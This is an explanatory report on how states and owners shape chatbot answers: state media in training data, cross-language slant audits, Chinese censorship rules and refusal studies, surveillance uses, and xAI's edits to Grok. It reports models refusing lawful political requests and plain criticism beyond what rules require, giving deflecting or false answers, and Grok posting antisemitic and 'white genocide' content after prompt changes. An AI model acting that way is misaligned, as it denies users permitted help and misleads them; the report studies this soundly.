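The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles. Newspapers had printed 530,694 of them from government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In the first study, they searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. Of its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million matched, or 1.64%. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but ranged from 3.3% to 24% for those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. The higher figures matter more because a model's answer about Xi probably depends mostly on text about politics.

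Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) announced that state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the data as Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is lopsided because it counts state text wherever it was copied but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia passages in the same way, they still found 12 times as many matches for state text as for Wikipedia.

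OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data and could have filtered this material out, so in the second study the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from the two companies completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as many as they did of the ordinary ones.

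The models probably completed the state phrases because the text was in their training data. Official language can be so formulaic that a model could predict an ending it wasn't trained on, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. This doesn't show that the text affected the views the models express, since a model could complete a party slogan and still criticise the party when asked about it.

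### Adding the text to a model

Only the third study changed the training data and measured the effect. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained one copy further on scripted Chinese news, another on unscripted Chinese news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English-language training in answering questions. Finally, they used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

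After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, and some of its answers were much more favourable. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 general web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles described a "hybrid" system, and the one trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country.

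All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, so part of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general. The extra effect of scripted news is better evidence of state influence, because the unscripted articles covered similar events.

The experiment can't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT. The researchers added the Chinese articles near the end of the small model's training, and text from late in training tends to affect a model more. A commercial developer would normally mix such articles into a far larger collection of text. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but couldn't do so with a commercial model.

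The extra training had the strongest effect on answers in Chinese and a weaker one on answers in Japanese and Korean, whose writing partly overlaps with Chinese. The researchers could therefore test commercial models without access to their training data. If state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

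In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers into one language so the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so neither the translation nor a warmer style in Chinese can explain the result.

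The researchers then used AI judges to test more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. At least in these two pairs, the more capable model had the bigger gap between languages.

Another possible explanation is that people who write in Chinese think more highly of China than people who write in English do, regardless of state media. The questions about other countries don't rule this out. However, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, and national pride explains this less well than coverage in the press of a government friendly to both. Public opinion and state media are also hard to separate in a country where censors delete criticism and people grow up reading official news.

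Researchers' questions may not resemble what people really ask, so the fifth study used about 950 questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and came from other sources. Most were from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the rest were from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

A slant could also spread through text that people ask a chatbot to write. In a sample of political requests in Chinese from the ChatGPT conversations, half were for text for a school essay or a work task, and only 30% were for information or an opinion. Someone who reads the text may not know that a chatbot wrote it, let alone that state media influenced the chatbot. None of the six studies measured whether such text changes anyone's views.

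### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland. The local press in these countries can affect a large share of the text written in that language. Spanish would be unsuitable because a Spanish-speaking government's outlets compete with those of many other countries.

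The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than the English one. In countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the English answer was more favourable. The pattern held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It didn't appear for questions about the United States and China, so the models weren't simply more favourable to all governments in the local languages.

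This is still only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much of their language is online. Developers may also have trained their models to be careful about certain rulers. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* describes a test in which researchers asked ten commercial models to write criticism of governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict such speech and 14% of those about five countries that don't. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws don't apply.

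Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi and all five about the king of Thailand, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Two other models refused nothing. Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the study for the board, stresses that the study doesn't establish the cause of the refusals, according to DCN, a network he belongs to. Biased training data is one possibility, and safety measures are another.

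Caution about local laws could explain part of the result for the 37 countries, but only if models are more cautious in the local language than in English. If a model avoids criticising Thailand's king equally in both languages, its caution doesn't affect the comparison. Caution also can't explain why Llama 2 changed its answers after it was trained on scripted news. Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state media best explains all six together. Their argument is convincing for China, where they found state media text in training data and showed that it can change a model's answers. It is less certain for the other countries, where they measured only the answers.

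### Results for newer models

The researchers tested these commercial models between November 2023 and February 2025, and the companies have since essentially retired them. The team therefore repeated three of the studies on 2026 models and published the results on a website, *Model Audit*. The site covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. According to Solomon Messing, who worked on the paper and built the site, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in current models is −0.89 across 38 countries (the original 37 and China), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

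A model can show a small gap between languages because its answers are slanted in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised China's political system. The researchers' *Cross-Model Audit* instead compares different models' answers in the same language, and V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. China's direct controls on its own models probably explain much of that, so comparing languages works better for foreign models.

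The reruns also leave out every question that a model refused in either language. This excluded 23.8% of the questions in the China audit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions. Excluding refusals makes it easier to compare what the models wrote, but it would hide any case where a model answers in English and refuses in Chinese, which users would notice.

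The newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory, but changes in method may account for some of the increase. As *Memorization Evidence* explains, the researchers let the newer models write up to four times as much and searched the whole reply for the closest match, so longer replies had more chances to match. They also told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones in the same model avoids this problem, and models still complete the state phrases at least as often.

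The experiment that gave Llama models extra training was not one of the three studies that were repeated. So the evidence that state text causes a slant still comes from small models, though much newer models show the slant too.

### How much state media there is

Another study, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), measured state media on the web for far more countries. The researchers extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from two public training datasets, though about half are repeats that turned up in more than one crawl of the web. They used an existing database to separate outlets that governments control from those, like the BBC, that are editorially independent.

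In the English-language data, the share of state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media of all kinds make up a tiny part of the English web, so this rise doesn't mean that government propaganda now makes up much of it. Multiplying the controlled share of state media by state media's share of all pages gives the last two rows of the table.

| Share of English-language pages | 2013 | 2025 |
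| --- | --- | --- |
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of state media | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole barely grew between these two dates, while independent public broadcasters almost disappeared from the data. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, which independent outlets did much more often. When a broadcaster blocks AI companies to protect its journalism, government-controlled outlets therefore make up a larger share of the remaining news. These figures exclude private newspapers, so they don't show how much of all news in the data comes from the state.

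The "controlled" label also covers media from governments that aren't authoritarian. In 2025, the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled, and the researchers applied that label to all earlier years. As a result, the United States has more controlled pages in English (about 9.2 million) than Russia (8.3 million). The controlled share also rises under the database's 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on applying the 2025 label to earlier years.

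State media supply a much larger share of web pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. A large share doesn't necessarily indicate propaganda, since independent public broadcasters supply 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards. But the Turkmen figure fits the results for the 37 countries, as Turkmenistan was among those with the least press freedom.

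For Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, well below the 1.64% that Waight's team found, but the two teams counted different things. Li's team counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight's counted copied state text on any site. Only 12% of the matches Waight's team found were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. This close agreement is partly luck, since the datasets and lists of sites differ, but it suggests that counting websites can miss most of the state text in a model's training data.

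### What chatbots find when they search

Training data affects a chatbot's answers without leaving a visible source. When a chatbot searches the web, users can see which outlets it cites, but the search results can also affect its answer. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as who owns Crimea. Four models answered after reading articles from state media. In some tests, the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, and in others they came from every country that claims the territory.

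State media articles moved the models' answers towards the claims of the government behind them. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers. When the models were given articles from all sides, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, the experiment's standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is a questionable standard for disputed territories. The experiment also used older models, and a normal search would return other sources too.

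*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined which outlets chatbots cite, using a public collection of questions that people had asked search-enabled chatbots. When people asked in their country's own language, the chatbots cited its state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. The plausible range is 1.46 to 1.87, based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries.

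Chatbots cited state-controlled outlets 1.01 times as often as the outlets' traffic would predict, and the commercial outlets 0.61 times as often. The ratio of roughly 1.65 (1.01 divided by 0.61) arose because chatbots cited commercial outlets less than expected, which suggests a cause other than a preference for state media. Paywalls and blocked crawlers may have kept chatbots from reaching the commercial outlets, but the study didn't test that explanation.

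State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations when people wrote in the national language and 6.0% when they wrote in English. Russia and China account for most of this difference. Chatbots cited Russian state media 5.3 times as often for Russian prompts as for English ones, and Chinese state media 2.5 times as often for Mandarin prompts. But the prompts weren't translations of each other, so the difference may partly reflect what people asked about. Someone writing in Russian, for example, may be asking about a local pension rule that only Russian outlets cover.

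The same study also tested five AI systems on a separate, larger dataset of English prompts, and none cited state-controlled outlets significantly more than the outlets' traffic would predict. Copilot cited them about half as much as expected. Carragher reasonably points out that a preference tied to the national language shouldn't show up in English, so these results neither support nor refute the main finding.

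The evidence is weaker when each country gets equal weight. When people used the national language, chatbots cited state-controlled outlets more than traffic predicted in seven of the ten countries tested. If each country were equally likely to fall above or below the prediction, seven or more would fall above it about 17% of the time. The median country had 2.71 times the expected share, but the plausible range ran from 0.14 to 9.87. The overall result may therefore reflect a few countries with many citations, and Carragher recommends treating the findings on AI as hypotheses for later studies.

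The search engine may matter as much as the model. FDD notes that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's own index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes repeating an audit of Persian answers about Iran because the original accidentally mixed two measurements. The new version requires each model to use its own search and returns an error if that isn't available. An auditor who doesn't check which search engine was used could blame a model for sources that another company's search engine returned.

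### Filtering out propaganda

A developer who wants to keep state propaganda out of a model has to act before training. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular texts after training without making the model worse. A company could instead train a model to give the same answers in every language, but they point out that this would hide the influence without removing it, so the shared answers could still be slanted.

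The Latvian company Tilde filtered the training data for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* says the company first removed websites on various blocklists, including sites under EU sanctions, which the law required it to remove. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the developers used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

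They argue that Russian law already restricts what people can say about these subjects. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can be imprisoned for up to 15 years, and another law bans what the state calls LGBT propaganda. The Russian text that remains online therefore mostly repeats the government's view, while writers in the model's other languages can disagree with each other. They also cite NewsGuard's disputed audit of the Pravda network, which is weaker evidence.

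The main objection to such filtering is that somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda. Tilde avoided judging individual documents by deleting whole subjects, so its filter would remove articles about the war by both a Kremlin columnist and a Russian exile who opposes it. It would also delete a gay Russian's account of their own life along with the hate speech that worried the developers. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as online forums.

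The developers haven't tested the model for political bias, so we don't know whether the filter removed a slant, introduced a different one or made little difference. They say no suitable tests exist for most of the model's languages. Researchers could train one small model on the filtered text and another on the full text, then compare their answers about the war, much as Waight's team did with Llama 2.

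Blocking websites instead of subjects would keep the exile's essay, but a blocklist of known government and news sites would miss 88% of the Chinese matches. Developers would also have to choose whose list to use. Under the 2025 labels in Li's dataset, a ban on controlled outlets would remove Voice of America and Radio Free Asia along with Russian and Chinese state media. A government could use the same technique to remove its critics' writing by labeling it propaganda.

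Deleting state-media pages does the most harm in languages with little text. State media account for 17.8% of the dataset's Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets publish 58.5% of those, so deleting the controlled outlets' pages would remove about 10% of everything the dataset has in Uyghur. Some of those pages may come from Radio Free Asia, which reports from outside China's control. Filtering also can't restore articles that censors deleted or that journalists were too afraid to write. To balance what remains, developers would need to find or pay for independent writing in Uyghur, and there may not be much of it.

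## Chatbots under state censorship and surveillance

A government with direct power over a chatbot can control it without influencing its training text. It can tell the company what the chatbot must refuse to answer, block foreign competitors and make the company report its users. China has the most detailed rules of this kind, and most research on censored chatbots is about Chinese models. Many of these models withhold political information or present it the way the government wants. Researchers have tested the models' answers but not whether those answers change what users believe.

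### China's rules

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power. The twelve official values include patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom, so the requirement to uphold them doesn't alone tell an engineer how a chatbot should answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

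Companies enforce the Measures under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch, Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They count 238 registrations in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

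Companies prepare by testing their models on lists of questions. Under a technical document that China's standards committee issued in February 2024, they need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when they assess services.

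Regulation continues after a chatbot is registered. From April to July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Pan and Xu quote its claim that the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that others got better at blocking politically sensitive content. The regulator may be exaggerating its success, but its account is the most direct evidence that official pressure changes both the training data and the filters of Chinese chatbots.

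Two newer sets of rules add to these duties. Since September 2025, companies have had to add visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated content. Rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. Providers of these chatbots must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

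### Refusals and wrong answers

In a peer-reviewed study, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They based the questions on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. The table shows the results in Chinese. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

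| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Models from outside China | 0–3% | 6–10% |

BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate of 8% is similar to that of the foreign models, but it answered only about 40% of the questions, and refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate. If the 8% is a share of all replies, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

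The gap could have causes other than censorship, such as different training text or less money for development. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which Chinese and foreign models differed much less. When asked the questions in English, the Chinese models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, but still far more often than the foreign ones. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing refusals, but one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

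Refusal rates vary so much with the model and the questions that a single figure for "Chinese AI" would mean very little. IANS's *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. *R1dacted* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 of 10,030 prompts.

### Criticising and organising

Research on Chinese social media has found that censors leave a lot of criticism of the government online but remove posts that could help people organise. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots make the same distinction, using 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity on 18 topics. Some requests only expressed an opinion, while others involved mobilising people, for example through a petition campaign. Half of the requests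 supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the place names (Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns) and the word for the government.

Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request when it was about China. General caution about politics can't explain this, because refusals depended on which city the request named. The models also refused to help with organising more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

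The models also refused some plain criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies restrict their models too broadly because answering a forbidden question is riskier for them than refusing a permitted one.

The study's comparison between countries is much weaker. Chinese models' extra refusals were more concentrated on political requests than on other harmful ones, by 18.4 percentage points. But the study covered only eight models, and 17 of the 70 ways to split them into two equal groups would have given a gap at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the gap.

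### Fewer refusals, more official views

Counting refusals also misses answers that avoid the question. In Liu and colleagues' study, Chinese models deflected 23% of requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not notice if the chatbot instead gives a fluent answer that describes detention camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centres.

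Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for both refusal and reframing in nine models that can interpret images. They showed the models photographs of sensitive subjects, asked about some of the same subjects in text, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. Two AI judges marked answers that advanced the Chinese government's account. The clearest trend was across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

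| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a move from refusal to reframing, but that explains only part of the increase. Even if every question the oldest model refused had later received an official-sounding answer, that would account for only 9 points of the 28-point rise. Most of the rise must come from questions the oldest model answered without the official account. Answers also became about four times as long, which left more room for a party phrase. The four models were small, and the newest has a different design, so the trend may not hold for Alibaba's largest models.

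Three human experts agreed only moderately about which answers advanced the official account. The main AI judge caught fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher than reported. The difference between Chinese and foreign models (13% versus 4%) is less certain, because the second judge found a much smaller gap and only two of the nine models came from outside China.

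A test of larger, newer models also found that refusal is no longer the main form of slant. Ozerov, working for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026). DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. China's standard may encourage this, since it limits how many political questions a model can refuse.

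The same models sometimes criticise the government bluntly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered yes and cited evidence from the United Nations and others. Models were also generally less favourable to China when a system prompt told them they were deployed in the US. Ozerov counts agreement with any official position as a pro-China lean, even when that position is true, so a score above zero doesn't always indicate propaganda.

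### What the US government measured

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI tested the models with 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with only 5% of the misleading talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

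CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since its earlier test and says the two sets of scores aren't comparable, so they don't show that Chinese models became more slanted.

CAISI isn't neutral. Its September announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But researchers without CAISI's interest in the outcome have also found a slant, and CAISI has published results that complicate its message, such as Kimi's low score in English. Its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July contain no censorship score, so its figures don't show how the newest models compare on censorship.

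### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's app has a filter that can interrupt an answer after the model has started to give it. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes the chatbot deleting its own answers about sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic and then erase the whole conversation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own computer without this kind of filter, because the company runs the filter separately from the model.

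Anything post-training has put into a model's weights remains when the weights are copied. *R1dacted* studied censorship in R1 when it runs locally, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites findings that this censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's answers. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has an obvious stake in the subject, but the findings are other researchers' work.

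The difference between hosted apps and downloadable weights may explain why audits disagree about whether chatbots' answers vary by language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, and found that the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. CAISI found large differences between languages. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloads DeepSeek's and Z.ai's weights and runs them on its own servers, and a company's hosted version could give different results. A filter in the app might apply in every language, while patterns learned in training might be stronger in Chinese. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different questions.

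Slant in the weights of Chinese models matters outside China because many companies build on them. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. A report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open models are widely used in the US and that much of this use is hard to track. Most of this use has nothing to do with politics, but Ozerov found that even in routine work, some models insert official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, and that OpenAI's latest image model does this too.

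Retraining can remove much of the slant. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen endorsed official positions less often, though the original slant sometimes remained. Lingua Sinica, a publication of the China Media Project, likewise found that a retrained DeepSeek could still give problematic answers about the subjects most sensitive to Beijing. The company CTGT had more success with a new model trained on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It expected the model to inherit some of the censorship and found that the censorship could be undone, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

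These results are compatible if retraining works well on the questions developers think to test and less well on the rest. A company that wants to use a Chinese model for a history app should therefore test the retrained version on new questions in both Chinese and English.

### Whether censorship changes beliefs

None of these audits involved people reading the answers, so any effect on beliefs is inferred. Pan and Xu argue that the effect depends on who is asking. Someone who already knows about the Tiananmen massacre may ask about it to test the chatbot and lose nothing when it refuses. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo and reads that he was a Japanese scientist learns something false. Censorship can also affect people who aren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao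 Zedong.

In a side experiment on persuasion by Velez and colleagues, the effect of a hidden slant about social media had mostly disappeared after nine weeks. Chatbot users in China may also get the same official message at school and in the news, which could stop the effect from fading, or could mean that the chatbot adds very little to what they already hear. A proper test would give some people in China a censored model and others an uncensored one, but it could endanger the participants.

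Refusing to help with a petition, on the other hand, can limit what people do even if it changes nobody's beliefs.

### Who can read the conversations

A chat log can reveal more than a list of searches because people explain themselves to chatbots. For example, anyone who obtained the log of the West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT would learn his politics.

Article 11 of China's Interim Measures forbids companies to pass on users' questions illegally, but Article 14 requires a company that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to keep the records and report the activity to the authorities. Inciting subversion is a crime in China, so this duty could cover political conversations. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of whole accounts as well as of single answers, so at least one company connects sensitive questions to the people who ask them,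 though this doesn't show that it tells the police.

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese authorities don't publish how often they request chat logs, so outsiders can't tell whether such requests are common or rare. The law may still discourage users from asking the chatbot questions, since they can't tell either.

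Democratic governments also obtain chat logs, usually through a court. In October 2025, US prosecutors who charged a man with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles cited images he had asked ChatGPT to create. OpenAI regularly publishes counts of the government requests it receives, which lets outsiders notice a sudden increase. Warrant requirements and published counts protect users, but they depend on current law, which could change during the years that logs may exist.

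### Chatbots as a tool for monitoring

Officials can also use chatbots to watch people who have never used one. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned. In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool that monitored Western social media for protests about China. The users claimed that the results went to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. In October 2025, it reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Some users had asked for help with proposals for monitoring social media, and one had asked for a plan to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people the user considered high-risk. OpenAI has also banned accounts in China that used ChatGPT to write posts for covert influence campaigns.

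In the monitoring cases, ChatGPT mostly helped with code and paperwork. The reports show that somebody wanted such systems but don't establish that anyone built them or that AI made them work better. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check how it linked an account to a government.

The reports also can't show how common this is. ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, so an official who uses it is taking an unusual risk. A police department could run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own computers without any company seeing its questions. OpenAI could describe these users only because it was able to examine their conversations, and people worry about governments having the same kind of access.

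### Blocking chatbots

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, months before it issued the Interim Measures. Blocking makes the censorship of domestic chatbots much more effective, because a person who gets a refusal from Ernie Bot can't simply ask ChatGPT instead. People can get around the block with a virtual private network, but the effort probably stops many who are only mildly curious.

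Other governments have blocked chatbots for different reasons. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, both times over privacy. Several governments have banned DeepSeek, in many cases only on officials' devices. These narrower bans protect government data without restricting the public's use of DeepSeek.

Turkey came closer to political censorship. In July 2025, after Grok produced insults about President Erdoğan, a court ordered a block on some of its content and prosecutors opened an investigation. The court acted on particular answers Grok had already given, whereas China's rules require companies to prevent such answers.

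There is much less public evidence that the governments of Russia, Vietnam and the Gulf states have given chatbot companies orders. Google's chatbot refused most questions about Putin in Russian, but nobody has shown that the Russian government asked for this. A company may censor its chatbot without an order because it fears losing access to a market or breaking a law against insulting a ruler. Auditors can measure the refusals, but they would need the company's internal records to find out the reasons for them.

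## Owners, campaigns and paid influence on chatbot answers

A chatbot's owner can change its politics without a law, by editing its instructions. Elon Musk's company xAI has edited Grok's instructions repeatedly, and it said it hadn't approved two of the changes. Outsiders usually have to publish web pages and hope that chatbots use them, and Israel has hired an American firm partly to publish such pages. Journalists and researchers have shown that some answers changed, but nobody seems to have measured whether users' opinions did.

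### Grok from February to July 2025

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI for changing the system prompt without approval.

The "white genocide" replies came three months later. Someone changed Grok's prompt on 14 May to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Users noticed quickly because Grok was answering in public on X. SpaceDaily reports that when one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots can make up explanations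 of their own behaviour, but xAI's statement confirmed that someone had given Grok an instruction of this kind.

xAI reversed the change. It promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), extra checks on employees who edit the prompt. It didn't say who was responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa himself. That is a reason to be suspicious of xAI's account, but it doesn't show who edited the prompt.

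In July, xAI made the changes openly. Over the 4 July weekend, it told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Late on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code around the model. Grok posted antisemitic comments for the next 16 hours, according to Maginative. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

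xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on 8 July and apologised three days later. It blamed outdated code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Many outsiders blamed the instruction. Both could be right, if the code exposed Grok to extremist posts and the instruction made it readier to imitate them. xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on 15 July, so the company evidently didn't think that line was the main problem.

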